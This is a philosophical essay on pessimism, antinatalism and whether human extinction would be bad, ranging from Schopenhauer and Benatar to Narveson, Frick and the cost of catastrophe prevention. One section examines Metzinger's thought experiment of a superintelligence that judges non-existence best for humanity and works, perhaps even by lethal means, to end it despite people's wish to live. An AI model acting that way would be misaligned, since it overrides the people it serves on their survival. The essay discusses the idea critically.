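Critics have long objected to the first step of Schopenhauer's argument because people often want things, such as good weather, without suffering when they don't get them. Simmons answers that Schopenhauer meant an active struggle to fill a lack, not idle wishing. The second step is harder to defend. The smell of somebody else's cooking can please a person who wasn't hungry or thinking about food, and a dancer enjoys the dance while it lasts. These examples seem to show that some pleasures are more than relief. Schopenhauer could fall back on the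 weaker claim that pain greatly outweighs pleasure, but he had no way of measuring either, and he feared that readers would dismiss the claim as a mere tirade about human misery.

In 1844 Schopenhauer tried an argument that does not depend on measuring how much good and evil life contains. He wrote that no good can make up for an evil that came before it, just as the happiness of thousands cannot undo one person's death in torment. If so, any suffering at all is enough to make the world something that should not exist. Simmons replies that people do accept hardship for the sake of their children or their own future, and seem to be compensated when things turn out well. Schopenhauer could answer that everyone was once an infant, and infants suffer without having accepted anything. But this shows at most that every life contains some suffering that nothing has made up for. To conclude that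 non-existence would be better, one must also assume that this suffering, however slight, outweighs everything good in the life. An adult who is glad to be alive despite having had colic as a baby does not seem to be mistaken.

Schopenhauer came closest to antinatalism in 1851, in a passage that Häyry and the antinatalist podcaster Amanda Sukenick reprint. He asked whether the human race would continue if people had children "by an act of pure reason alone", and suggested that sympathy would lead them to spare the next generation the burden of existence. But he did not call for extinction. He avoided moral commands and recommended compassion and, for those who fully understood what life is like, the renunciation of desire. If everyone became an ascetic, humanity might well die out, but only through many personal decisions.

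### Whether a pessimist would pull the lever

In *The End of the World*, Leslie claimed that Schopenhauer's pessimism would encourage someone in power to pull a lever that ended humanity. The philosopher Ignacio Moya calls this an error in *Pessimism and Human Extinction* (2022), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog. Moya points out that Schopenhauer thought all beings were fundamentally one will, so another creature's torment is in some sense also one's own and compassion is the reasonable attitude. He adds that Schopenhauer recognised no duties, and so no duty to end anything.

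The point about duties gives little protection, since a philosopher who issues no commands does not forbid pulling the lever either. Compassion is a better reason not to pull it, but only if a painless death harms the people who die, which is hard to explain for someone who thinks non-existence preferable. Schopenhauer also argued against suicide that death destroys only the individual, while the will goes on striving in other forms. On his metaphysics, pulling the lever would therefore achieve nothing. Many modern readers might accept his description of life but not his metaphysics, and they would lose this reason for leaving the lever alone. Leslie was therefore wrong about Schopenhauer, but his worry makes some sense if it concerns such readers.

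Eduard von Hartmann, who became famous with *Philosophy of the Unconscious* (1869), thought people cling to life because of three illusions: that they are already happy, that they will be happy after death, and that humanity will be happy in the future. He expected education to gradually dispel these illusions and make people more discontented. He therefore wanted civilisation to advance until humanity understood its situation well enough to end its own existence. He condemned individual suicide as selfish. According to The Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive, a University of Utah collection, he hoped that all of humanity would one day unite in willing its own non-existence, after which there would be "no more volition, activity, or time".

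Philipp Mainländer, who admired Schopenhauer, thought that the whole universe was moving from existence towards nothing. *Pessimismus, Egoismus, Sozialdemokratie* (Gräfrath, 1996) describes how he extended pessimism beyond living things into cosmology and theology, and derived moral demands even less conventional than Schopenhauer's. Mainländer believed that God was a simple unity that existed before the world and broke up into it. *Aniquilación y extinción* (Gámez, 2026) explains that he made sense of the Christian Trinity by changing the tense, so that God *was*, while Christ and the Holy Spirit *are*. Christ stands for humanity's common movement, and the Holy Spirit for its goal, non-existence. Humanity would probably reach that goal after founding an ideal state. Mainländer advised people to have no children in the meantime, though he did not condemn suicide.

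Of these three philosophers, Hartmann fits Leslie's worry best. Mainländer recommended something that each person can refuse, while Hartmann saw the end of everything as the purpose of history and imagined it happening in a single act. That act would also kill animals, which cannot consent to it. But Hartmann thought it required an educated and united humanity, so a ruler who acted alone would not meet his conditions.

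The German writer Ulrich Horstmann dropped those conditions. In *Das Untier* ("The Monster", 1983) he presented nuclear annihilation as the proper end of human history, though readers disagree about how literally he meant it. Horstmann suggested that Schopenhauer and Hartmann would have sympathised. Gámez objects that this ignores *Bildung*, the education and self-cultivation that both Hartmann and Mainländer thought humanity must achieve before its release. The omission makes a great practical difference because nuclear weapons already existed, while educating everyone until they agreed to die out would take centuries and might never succeed.

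Moya writes that no pessimist would ever pull the lever to cause human extinction. This is believable only because he reserves the word "pessimist" for the nineteenth-century tradition. His more useful claim, in *Human Extinction in the Pessimist Tradition*, is that pessimists can support efforts to prevent extinction, because people who already exist have an interest in suffering less, and the disasters that might kill everyone would be dreadful to live through. In practice, such a pessimist would support much the same precautions as a negative utilitarian.

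### Benatar's asymmetry

Some later pessimists made childlessness their main recommendation. In 1933 the Norwegian philosopher Peter Wessel Zapffe told humanity to "be infertile and let the earth be silent after ye". The argument that academic philosophers now discuss most comes from the South African philosopher David Benatar, who gave it in full in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). He compares a world in which a person exists with one in which that person never does.

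| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present: bad | Absent: good |
| Pleasure | Present: good | Absent: not bad |

Hardly anyone disputes that pain is bad and pleasure is good for people who exist. Benatar claims that if a person never exists, the absence of pain is still good, but the absence of pleasure is not bad, because nobody is deprived of it. On this view, never existing is better with respect to pain, and existing has no corresponding advantage with respect to pleasure. Benatar concludes that coming into existence is always a net harm if the life contains any pain at all, however happy it is otherwise.

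A natural reply is that "good" is still better than "not bad", so existence is better than non-existence as far as pleasure is concerned. Benatar answers with two imaginary people. Sick often falls ill but recovers quickly, while Healthy never falls ill and has no capacity for quick recovery. The capacity is good for Sick, but Healthy is no worse off without it. The comparison is not very convincing, because quick recovery is valuable only to people who get ill, whereas pleasure seems worth having for its own sake.

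Benatar's main defence of the right-hand column is that it explains ordinary judgements. Most people think a couple have a duty not to conceive a child who would live in agony, but they don't think anyone has a duty to conceive a child because it would be happy. We also feel sorry for people who live in misery in a foreign country, but we don't grieve for happy Martians who never existed.

Critics ask for whom the absence of pain is good if nobody exists. Benatar replies that we judge it by the interests of the person who would otherwise have existed. But that person would also have had an interest in pleasure. If such interests count, the absence of pleasure should be bad, and if they do not, the absence of pain should be neutral. Either way, the asymmetry between pain and pleasure disappears. The ordinary judgements that Benatar appeals to also have other explanations. A duty not to cause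 harm may be stricter than a duty to provide benefits, and raising a child is a heavy burden that nobody should have to take on for the sake of someone who does not exist. These explanations account for many of the same judgements without implying that a life of bliss with a single pinprick is worse than no life. Benatar accepts that implication of his view, and adds that real lives contain much greater suffering.

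### Mogensen's objection

The Oxford philosopher Mogensen (2023) argues in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that even if Benatar is right about all four cells, Benatar's conclusion does not follow. Mogensen imagines three possibilities for a man called Csaba and assigns numbers to his well-being in two periods in each.

| | First period | Second period |
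|---|---|---|
| Csaba never lives | – | – |
| A mild life | 1 | 1 |
| A mixed life | 5 | −1 |

Benatar says that the mild life, which contains pleasure and no pain, is neither a harm nor a benefit compared with never existing. The mixed life surely goes better for Csaba than the mild one, since a little suffering brings him much more happiness. If never existing were better than the mixed life, as Benatar claims, it would also be better than the mild life. But Benatar has said that never existing is not better than the mild life. So it cannot be better than the mixed life either, despite the pain that life includes.

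On this account, Benatar wrongly assumes that something bad plus something neutral always adds up to something bad. He could keep the assumption by denying that anyone is ever better off for suffering now in return for greater happiness later, but this would count against most visits to the dentist. Or he could say that the value of a pleasure changes with the comparison. A missing pleasure would then deprive Csaba of something when we compare two lives he might lead, but not when we compare living with never existing. This is closer to the spirit of Benatar's theory, but he would have to explain how one option can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

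Mogensen applies similar reasoning to whole populations. Many philosophers who are not antinatalists accept the procreation asymmetry, the view that adding a miserable person makes the world worse, while adding a happy one makes it neither better nor worse. The philosopher Nils Holtug saw a threat in this view because it seems to make extinction preferable. If the last people on Earth had children, some of their many descendants would be miserable, which would count against having children, and the happiness of the others would count for nothing.

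Suppose a woman called Afryea has a well-being of 5. We could add Beom-seok and Csaba at 1 each, which the procreation asymmetry treats as neutral, or we could add them at −1 and 5. The second arrangement is plausibly better than the first, since Beom-seok's well-being is 2 lower but Csaba's is 4 higher. If so, the second arrangement cannot be worse than Afryea alone, because the first was no worse than Afryea alone. This holds even though the second includes a life not worth living. Someone who accepts the procreation asymmetry can therefore let a mostly happy humanity continue, even if a minority are miserable.

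The procreation asymmetry does not make extinction desirable, but it may leave little reason to prevent it. Mogensen shows that if adding happy people can cancel out something bad, it can also cancel out something good, so the benefits that future generations bring to others might not make survival better than extinction.

### How bad life is, and whether death is worse

Benatar's second argument does not depend on the first. He thinks that human lives are much worse than people believe and that "even the best lives are very bad". He argues that people remember good things more readily than bad ones, adapt to their misfortunes, and compare their lives with those of others who are just as badly off. They also barely notice how much of an ordinary day they spend hungry, tired, too hot or too cold. He concludes that people's reports of happiness are poor evidence of how good their lives are.

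Such biases are real, and they are a reason to adjust self-reports downward. But Klampfer (2024), in *Miserable, Meaningless Lives and Unwelcome Deaths*, notes that according to several critics, Benatar may have shown that lives are worse than people think without showing that they are bad. To show that they are bad, he measures them against the best life that is logically possible, but a human life can fall far short of that standard and still be good. Klampfer compares Benatar's approach to belittling Eliud Kipchoge's marathon in under two hours because a pronghorn antelope could cover the distance in forty-five minutes.

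Benatar's pessimism about life does not lead him to welcome death. He argues that a life not worth starting may still be worth continuing, because people who exist usually have an interest in going on living, while those who never exist have no such interest. Death is also bad, in his view, because it annihilates the person. He therefore considers both life and death evils, and the only way to spare anyone both is not to bring them into existence.

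Klampfer thinks that Benatar hugely overstates how bad death is, and that Benatar's own assumptions imply that death is usually better than continued life. This matters to human survival because Benatar's objection to killing rests partly on the harm death does to the person killed. Even if Klampfer is right, his conclusion is only about what is good for a person. Someone who wants to live can object to being killed without proving that her life is going well. An antinatalist who respected that objection would have no more reason to kill people than anyone else.

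### Dying out without killing

Benatar distinguishes killing-extinction, in which something or someone kills the members of a species before their time, from dying-extinction, in which they die naturally and nobody replaces them. He thinks it would be better if there were no more people, but he accepts only dying-extinction as a means, because killing-extinction cuts short the lives of people who have an interest in continuing them.

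A sudden end to births would also be cruel, because the last generation would grow old with nobody to farm, nurse or repair the water supply. Benatar therefore considers a phased extinction, in which people go on having some children, but fewer each time, so that only a small final generation is left without support. On his own view, every one of those children is harmed by being born. If each generation were half the size of the one before, a population of 8 billion would be followed by 4 + 2 + 1 + … billion people, or about 8 billion extra lives. If each were a tenth the size, there would be fewer than 900 million extra lives, but the first of those generations would have one member for every ten old people. Benatar has to weigh harm to people who need not exist against harm to those who already do. Other antinatalists are uneasy about this kind of calculation, but anyone who refuses to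 create a person for the benefit of others must accept an abrupt end to births.

Some antinatalists would rather not talk about extinction. The activist Lawrence Anton says that he is against procreation, not for extinction, even though ending procreation would very probably lead to extinction. Häyry and Sukenick (2024), in *Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption*, test this position with the doctrine of double effect, a Catholic principle that allows some acts with bad side effects. Under this doctrine, the bad result must not be the means of achieving the good one. Refusing to have children meets this condition because it prevents suffering directly and extinction comes later, whereas pressing a button that destroys humanity would prevent suffering by means of extinction. But the doctrine also requires that the person would avoid the bad result if possible.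 An antinatalist who thinks future lives will be bad can hardly wish for humanity to continue, since that would mean more of those lives.

Häyry and Sukenick accept voluntary extinction. They regard people who want only some groups to stop having children, such as the poor or those with genetic diseases, as selective supporters of birth. They also find Benatar's asymmetry hard to understand and his bleak view of life unlikely to persuade anyone who does not already share it. They argue instead that having children makes life meaningful only for people who were brought up to think so before they could judge for themselves, and that parents corrupt themselves morally when they do the same to their children. This is factually doubtful, since plenty of parents do not much care whether they will have grandchildren, and many people who chose parenthood late, after years of doubt, find it meaningful.

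The two also disagree about how far to go. Sukenick would make wild animals extinct too, to end their suffering, and thinks Häyry's requirement to respect autonomy neglects them. The movements differ in a similar way. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, founded in 1991, asks people to stop breeding so that the rest of nature can recover. Efilism, which emerged in 2011 and takes its name from "life" spelled backwards, aims to end all life. This difference bears on the risk of violence because animals cannot agree to stop breeding. Efilists therefore can never reach their goal by consent alone, though they hope to reach it peacefully.

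### How long dying out would take

Voluntary extinction would probably be slow, because not everybody would stop at once. Suppose each generation were half the size of the one before, which would happen if women had about one child each. Treating today's 8 billion people as a single generation, the number left after twenty generations would be

8,000,000,000 ÷ 2<sup>20</sup> ≈ 7,600.

If a generation lasts thirty years, the population would fall below 10,000 after about 600 years and to one person after about a thousand. Unlike a nuclear war, the decline would be reversible for nearly all that time, because a generation that changed its mind would only have to raise more children.

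The usual reply to fears of antinatalism is that antinatalists without children cannot raise children who share their belief. Suppose that 99 per cent of the world adopts the belief and halves its numbers every generation, while the other 1 per cent, or 80 million people, does not and grows by a fifth each generation. The total falls to about 350 million after seven generations and then begins to rise. After twenty generations, the growing group numbers about 3 billion and the shrinking group about 7,500. Antinatalism therefore mainly eliminates the groups that adopt it, as long as some other group keeps having children and raises most of them to do the same.

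But people do not get their beliefs only from their parents. Catholic priests and nuns have renounced children for many centuries, and the Church has recruited their successors from other people's families. Antinatalists recruit through books, podcasts and videos, which can reach the holdouts' children too. In the example, the group would shrink if more than one in six of those children grew up to reject parenthood. A group with larger families, which would otherwise grow by half each generation, could lose a third of its children before it declined. For extinction, antinatalists would have to persuade enough children in every such group, generation after generation, including in communities that keep their children away from the outside world to prevent such influence. The Shakers, an American religious sect that required celibacy, show how hard it is to keep recruiting. They had several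 thousand members in the nineteenth century and have since dwindled to a handful.

David Pearce, a childless British philosopher who calls himself a soft antinatalist, considers voluntary extinction a sociological impossibility. He hopes instead that genetic engineering will free future people from suffering. "Impossibility" is a little strong, but voluntary extinction would require virtually everyone to stop having children. Low birth rates could still shrink and weaken societies, but they probably have little to do with antinatalist philosophy, since most people who have few children have never heard of Benatar.

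### Metzinger's benevolent superintelligence

Human antinatalists have to persuade people who mostly want humanity to continue. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, Metzinger (2017) asks what would happen if the antinatalist were a mind that everyone acknowledged as wiser than themselves. He imagines a superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses humans in every field, including moral reasoning. Its makers have made it altruistic, so it respects human interests and the values they gave it.

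This AI studies the inner lives of all sentient creatures and discovers that they suffer much more than they realise. It agrees with Popper that suffering has an urgency that happiness lacks, and it infers from people's moral intuitions that they care more about minimising suffering than about increasing joy. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth. Humans cannot see this because of what Metzinger calls "existence bias", an evolved habit of doing almost anything to stay alive.

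The AI's next step is less clear. Metzinger writes that it "decides to act benevolently", and later imagines it gently trying to convince people to bring the biological phase of life to a peaceful end. He says antinatalists generally would not demand killing anyone who already exists. Häyry and Sukenick say that in the same thought experiment the machine might painlessly wipe out humanity. Metzinger's text does not go that far, but nothing in the AI's reasoning about suffering rules it out. He predicts that most people would immediately declare war on such a machine. Whether the AI would then remain peaceful depends on how it weighs people's wishes when it believes they come from a bias.

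Metzinger wanted to show that a superior moral thinker could conceivably arrive at antinatalism out of compassion, even if its makers had given it the right values. He did not intend the scenario as a prediction and assigned it no probability. Much of the debate about AI concerns machines that pursue the wrong goals, but Metzinger's machine pursues humanity's own goals and reaches a conclusion that almost nobody would accept. People would then have to decide whether they trusted its reasoning more than their wish to survive.

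Metzinger admits that the scenario's empirical assumption, that suffering is much more common than creatures realise, may be false, or that people might make it false through meditation, drugs or changes to the brain, perhaps with the AI's help. He doubts that this would rescue wild animals. The step from "nobody can suffer from not existing" to "non-existence is in their best interest" is also difficult to defend, because beings who never exist have no interests for the AI to serve. If the AI considers the interests they would have had, it faces the same problem as Benatar, since many of them would have wanted to live.

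Lukas Gloor, a researcher who himself thinks there are good reasons to give suffering priority, objects to how Metzinger sets up the problem. In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, he argues that there is no single correct way to teach a machine ethics. If the makers tell the AI to infer people's values from their choices, it will never conclude that people's attachment to life is a bias, because that attachment is among the values it infers. If the makers tell it to work out what people would want after correcting their inconsistencies, it might reach antinatalism, but only if the makers had allowed the wish to live to count as an inconsistency. Humans would then have made the important decision before the machine began to reason.

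This is a good objection to treating the AI's verdict as a discovery, and Metzinger may partly agree, since he denies that there are moral facts for it to discover. Gloor recommends that anyone who builds such a machine look for aims that people with very different values can support, which would almost certainly exclude universal antinatalism. But designers who ignored that advice and shared the pessimists' view of life could build antinatalism into the machine's instructions and then present the result as the judgement of a superior mind.

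## The denial that merely possible people matter

Many philosophers who think that most lives go well still see little wrong with extinction in itself, because they give no moral weight to merely possible people. They agree with Benatar that nobody misses out on happiness by never being born, but they disagree with him that being born is a harm. They have no reason to want humanity to end, but Leslie feared that they also have too little reason to prevent it.

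### Narveson on making people happy

The philosopher Jan Narveson arrived at this position while defending utilitarianism. Critics had objected that utilitarians must have as many children as they can, provided the children would be more happy than miserable. In *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, Narveson (1967) replied that the critics had misread the principle. On his reading, utilitarians want everyone who exists to be as happy as possible, which doesn't imply anything about how many people there should be.

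Narveson's argument starts from the claim that we owe every duty to somebody, so we must be able to say whose happiness an act would change. Suppose *N* people have an average happiness of 1, and a couple could have a child with a happiness of 2. The average would rise to (*N* + 2) ÷ (*N* + 1). He compares this with a king who promises the people of Fervia a great increase in their general happiness because a city of very happy Martians is about to join the country. The average goes up, but no Fervian is happier. The birth doesn't make the child happier than before either, since the child didn't exist before.

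J. J. C. Smart could not help preferring a universe of two million happy beings to one of a million equally happy beings, though he did not know how to argue with someone who felt otherwise. Narveson thought there was nothing to argue about, because the preference was a matter of taste. He compared the supposed duty to create happy people with a duty to make promises. We ought to keep the promises we make, but we have no duty to make as many as possible just to have more to keep. He later wrote that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

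The slogan expresses what philosophers now call a person-affecting view, according to which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who does or will exist. On the main rival, the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more well-being overall, no matter who has it.

Narveson did recognise a duty not to have a child who would be miserable. That looks inconsistent, because on his account being born cannot make anyone better or worse off. He answered that people break a duty to prevent suffering only if somebody suffers whom they could have spared. A couple who knowingly have a child with a lifelong painful disease break that duty, but a couple who decide against having a happy child break none, since there is nobody they have failed to make happy. This answer works if every duty concerns how people fare once they exist. Someone who thinks we also have a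 duty to bring about happy lives will say that the second couple broke it. Narveson's argument cannot rule out such a duty, so he has to rely on his claim that we owe every duty to somebody.

At the end of the article he asked whether a universe with people in it would be morally better than one without, and he thought it would not, at least on utilitarian grounds, though people might well prefer it. In *On the survival of mankind*, Narveson (1983) found no duty to prolong the species in contractualism or libertarianism either, because people who do not exist cannot join a social contract or hold rights against us. He regarded survival as an interest that people share, and he opposed forcing anyone to have children, or to have genetically better ones, to ensure it.

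Narveson had given up utilitarianism by the time he returned to the subject in *Population and Having Children Now*. He agrees there that the existence of people with good lives is a good thing and a reason to have children. He still denies that existence benefits the people created, and he thinks nobody may compel others to act on that reason. This position is much milder than the doctrine Leslie attacked. It allows that extinction would be the loss of something good, though not a loss that anyone may be forced to prevent.

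### The contractualist version

Contractualists reach a similar result from a different theory of wrongness. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, describe two limits Scanlon places on reasons for rejecting a principle. The reasons may not appeal to impersonal values, such as the splendour of science, and only the reasons of individuals count, so a million small complaints do not add up to a large one.

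Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applied this theory to extinction in 2017. She argued that people can object to a principle only if it burdens them. Someone who is never created bears no burden, and so cannot object to a principle that allows us not to create them. She therefore rejected two common explanations of why extinction would be wrong, that it would prevent many people from being born and that rational life and civilisation would be lost. She accepted two others, that existing people might suffer or die early and that the approaching end might traumatise them.

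The interests of existing people are enough to condemn a violent extinction. Everyone who died in a nuclear war could reasonably reject a principle that allowed it, and so could the victims of Ninian Smart's painless weapon, who would lose years of life that they wanted. Narveson's utilitarian would also condemn the killing, because it would take happiness away from them.

Voluntary extinction is different. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, discusses the British philosopher Jonathan Glover's case of a pill that makes everyone who takes it as well off as possible but also sterile. If everyone in the world freely took it, humanity would end with them and nobody would have a complaint, so Narveson and Finneron-Burns would have to permit this. They could still condemn someone who slipped the drug into the water supply, because many people want children.

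Real people might not be as content as the people Glover imagines. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that from an impersonal point of view it does not matter when humanity ends, but that people reasonably want successors who will remember them and value their work. Handfield, in *A good exit*, adds that some generation must be the last and have no such successors. If the people alive now delay extinction, they avoid this loss, and the later people who suffer it instead are no worse off, since they would otherwise never have existed. So person-affecting reasons always favour going on a little longer.

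By the same reasoning, an exception Narveson made in 1967 becomes surprisingly important. He thought there might be a duty to have children if the existing population would suffer without them, and he expected this to be extremely rare. But nearly any last generation would suffer without children, if only because it would grow old with nobody to look after it. Each generation would then have a reason to produce the next, and humanity might continue indefinitely even if nobody owed anything to possible people. That reason would disappear if machines could care for the old and people no longer minded being the last.

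### Leslie's empty Earth

Leslie argued in *Why Not Let Life Become Extinct?* (1983) that Earth would be "sadly underpopulated" if all life on it had died. He was opposing two groups. One thinks life's absence would be preferable because living can be nasty. The other, with which he associates Narveson, thinks it could not be sad because nobody would be there to be sad about it.

The second group's reasoning is weak if it is only about feelings. When a hermit dies young in his sleep, it may be that nobody, including him, ever feels the loss, but he has still lost many years of life. However, the hermit existed and had something to lose, and Narveson denies that either is true of possible people.

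So a loss can go unregretted, but showing that the absence of people would be such a loss takes a further argument. Leslie supplied one in *The End of the World* by defending objective value. If some things are good regardless of how anyone feels about them, an Earth without people can lack something good even though nobody is left to notice. He was also firmer than Smart about population size. In a note to the 1983 article, he wrote that average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their average happiness, seemed to him fatally defective because it gives no reason to double a population when happiness would be distributed exactly as before. Anyone who agrees with Narveson that this is a matter of taste will not consider it a defect.

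### Parfit's comparison of 99 and 100 per cent

In 1984, Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most readers to think that the greater difference was between peace and the first war, but he thought that losing the last 1 per cent would matter more. He reasoned that Earth would stay habitable for at least another billion years and that civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, so the second war might prevent nearly all of civilisation's history.

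With today's population, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people and the second would kill 80 million more than the first. If only these deaths count, the difference between peace and the first war is 99 times as great as the difference between the two wars. If possible people also count, the difference between the wars can be far greater. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated in 1983 that about 500 trillion people were still to come if humanity kept its population steady for ten million years. If the survivors of the first war could recover and have that many descendants, the difference between the wars would be about 63,000 times as great as the difference between peace and the first war.

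The comparison does not prove that possible people count, because Narveson could accept the arithmetic and still give the 500 trillion possible people no weight. But many people who have never thought about the question find the second war worse by more than 80 million extra deaths can explain, and Narveson would have to call this a matter of taste. Counting possible people is not necessarily safer for humanity, since anyone who counts them may also count the happier beings who could replace us.

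### Whether possible people have a claim on us

Beard and Kaczmarek think contractualists can count possible people without giving up their theory. They reject one way of doing so, which treats never existing as equal to a life that is neither good nor bad. Everyone we failed to create would then have a strong complaint, and since almost any principle affects who is born, contractualists would have to reject almost every principle. As Finneron-Burns noted, even everyday activities would be wrong.

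Beard and Kaczmarek rely instead on a posthumous paper by Parfit. Parfit argued that a good life can be good for the person who has it without being better for her than never existing. He proposed that an outcome is in one way worse if it benefits people less than another outcome would have. On this principle, a possible person has no burden to complain of, but she would be glad to be alive if we created her, and Beard and Kaczmarek think this gives us a reason to create her. They accuse Finneron-Burns of considering only burdens, when people also have an interest in receiving benefits.

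Finneron-Burns also argues that a person must exist to have interests, and that existence cannot itself be an interest. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that we can still say that being created for a life of misery would be against someone's interests. Their answer is not decisive, because Finneron-Burns can say, as Narveson did, that the miserable person will be there to complain and the uncreated happy person will not.

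Even if Beard and Kaczmarek are right, their argument may add little to the contractualist case against extinction. They hold that the claims of possible people need not be equivalent to those of existing people, and the claims must be weaker if everyday life is to remain permissible. But Scanlon compares complaints one at a time, so five hundred trillion weak claims to be created are no stronger than one, and a single existing person who would have to make a large sacrifice might outweigh them all. A contractualist could therefore recognise the loss of future people as a reason against extinction while giving it far less importance than Parfit did.

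The American philosopher Melinda Roberts defends a modified version of Narveson's position against Jeff McMahan, who considers extinction the worst outcome that is practically possible. She concedes that merely possible people matter for their own sakes, and that a happy life benefits the person who has it, so that never existing is a loss. But on her "loss distinction thesis", a person's loss counts against an outcome only if that person exists in it. For example, the loss to a child who is hit by a car counts against an outcome, but the loss to a child who never exists in it does not.

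Roberts calls the resulting view restricted neutrality. If nobody who exists anyway is affected, extinction is neither better nor worse than survival, provided that no other available outcome would be better still for the additional people. She adds the proviso to answer an argument by the philosopher John Broome. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child with a well-being of 3, or the same child with a well-being of 6. If adding a child always left the world as good as before, the second and third outcomes would both be as good as the first, and therefore as good as each other. But the third is plainly better than the second. Roberts replies that the second outcome is worse than both others, because the child exists in it and could have been better off.

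McMahan argues that if a child's future misery counts against creating her, a child's future happiness should count in favour. Roberts answers that the miserable child exists in the outcome where she suffers her loss, while the happy child would not exist in the outcome where she misses out on happiness. This is a real difference, though McMahan may still ask why it should decide the matter. To show that it does, Roberts describes holding a bobcat kitten she could rescue, and argues that creating twenty happy kittens would not make up for leaving this one to suffer. Most people will agree, but they could do so because they think existing animals have much stronger claims than possible ones, which still leaves possible ones with some claim. Roberts objects that defenders of this two-tier view tend not to say how many possible lives would balance one existing life. That omission is a weakness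 in their view, but it hardly shows that no number of possible lives would be enough.

McMahan also imagines that we could settle a distant planet, where most people would have good lives and a smaller number would have lives not worth living. If the misery counts and the happiness does not, settling the planet seems to be wrong, which even Roberts finds hard to believe. She therefore looks at the prospects of each possible settler. Suppose nine in ten will have a well-being of 10 and the rest −10. Each then has an expected well-being of

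0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8.

Parents may take a gamble like this for an existing child whose life would otherwise be worth nothing to her, and Roberts thinks we may do the same for the settlers.

However, she accepts that the settled planet, with its miserable minority, is a worse outcome than the empty one. Her view is therefore less neutral about extinction than its name suggests. Any real human future will contain some people whose lives are not worth living, so an extinction that harmed nobody now alive would apparently be the better outcome, even if we may permissibly prevent it. Mogensen's argument about Afryea, in which adding a happy population with a miserable minority is not worse than adding nobody, is a reason to doubt that ranking.

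McMahan has a difficulty of his own, which Roberts quotes. If we have only a weak reason to create a happy person, our reason to avoid extinction is also weaker than many people believe. If the reason is strong, couples have a duty to have children far more often than most people would accept. One possible reply is that a couple's reason to have one child is weak and easily outweighed by the burdens of parenthood, while the reasons to create trillions of people add up to a strong reason for humanity to survive. But anyone who adds up weak reasons like this may have to demand large sacrifices from living people for a minute improvement in humanity's chances, a conclusion Roberts calls fanatical.

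### Frick's appeal to humanity itself

Johann Frick agrees with Narveson that we have no reason to multiply happy lives, but thinks there are still moral reasons to keep humanity going. In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), he argues that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. People who value a language or an animal species want it to last, not merely to have as many speakers or members as possible. Frick thinks humanity calls for the same response. He grants that not everything valuable does, since someone can appreciate a concert without wishing it would never end.

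Frick also avoids a well-known problem for person-affecting views. Almost any large policy affects when couples meet and conceive, so, as Handfield observes, it will probably have produced an entirely different set of people after a century or so. If we ruin the climate, the people who live with the results would not have existed otherwise, and as long as their lives are worth living, none of them is worse off. A strict person-affecting view therefore gives no grounds for objecting on their behalf. Frick holds that if somebody exists, their well-being matters, whoever they are. In his example, one person has a well-being of 5 and a second person also exists. It is better for the second person to be someone with 5 than someone else with 3, even though neither possible second person benefits.

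Frick thinks that adding a happy person and adding nobody are often on a par, meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal. Broome objects that this kind of neutrality is "greedy". If a policy harms living people and also adds new ones, the additions can stop the overall result from being worse than before. Frick accepts that neutrality can work this way. Broome concludes that neutrality is false and that the absence of so many future people must matter a great deal. He leans towards thinking that their absence would be bad, but does not think anyone can know yet.

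Frick explicitly leaves open how weighty the reasons to preserve humanity are and what they are reasons to do. A government setting a budget would need to know both. It is also not obvious what has the value. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns points out that philosophers use the word in many different ways, with no clear agreement on what it means. If it means the species, a few thousand healthy people would keep it in existence, and Frick's argument would support maintaining a well-stocked refuge more clearly than maintaining a world of billions. A few thousand people might not be enough to sustain humanity if the word means civilisation.

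### A programme that cuts the risk by 1 in 10,000

Suppose a government could buy a programme that reduces the chance of a sudden extinction by 1 in 10,000. The programme would save 800,000 lives in expectation if we count only the 8 billion people now alive, and 50 billion if we count the 500 trillion future people in Sagan's estimate. Whether that difference changes the government's decision depends on the programme's price.

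| Who counts | Expected lives saved | Cost per life if the programme costs $10 billion | Cost per life if it costs $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 800,000 | $12,500 | $12.5 million |
| Sagan's future people | 50 billion | $0.20 | $200 |

At $10 billion, the programme is a bargain whether or not one counts future people. At $10 trillion, it is still cheap for someone who counts Sagan's future people, but a government that counted only the living could probably save more of them by spending the money on hospitals. Denying that merely possible people matter would therefore lead a government to neglect prevention that was very expensive or reduced the risk by very little.

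Sagan's figure exaggerates the difference, because it assumes that humanity will avoid every other disaster for ten million years. If humanity faced a 1 per cent chance of extinction every century, it could expect to last about another hundred centuries. At 8 billion people a century, that makes 800 billion future people, of whom the programme would save 80 million in expectation. This is 100 times the expected number of living people saved, rather than the 62,500 times implied by Sagan's figure.

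The sum for living people also depends on how extinction would happen. If the programme had prevented a slow decline through childlessness, it would have saved none of their lives. A disaster two centuries from now would also kill nobody alive today, but Narveson would still count its victims, because he excludes only people who will never exist.

### What prevention is worth to people now alive

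Preventing catastrophes seems to cost little enough that the denial makes little difference. Shulman and Thornley reach this conclusion in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, using the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies apply to traffic and pollution rules. They consider nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. Their ten-year programme includes prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, safer laboratories, arms control and research on AI safety. The items add up to about $320 billion, and Shulman and Thornley allow for $400 billion.

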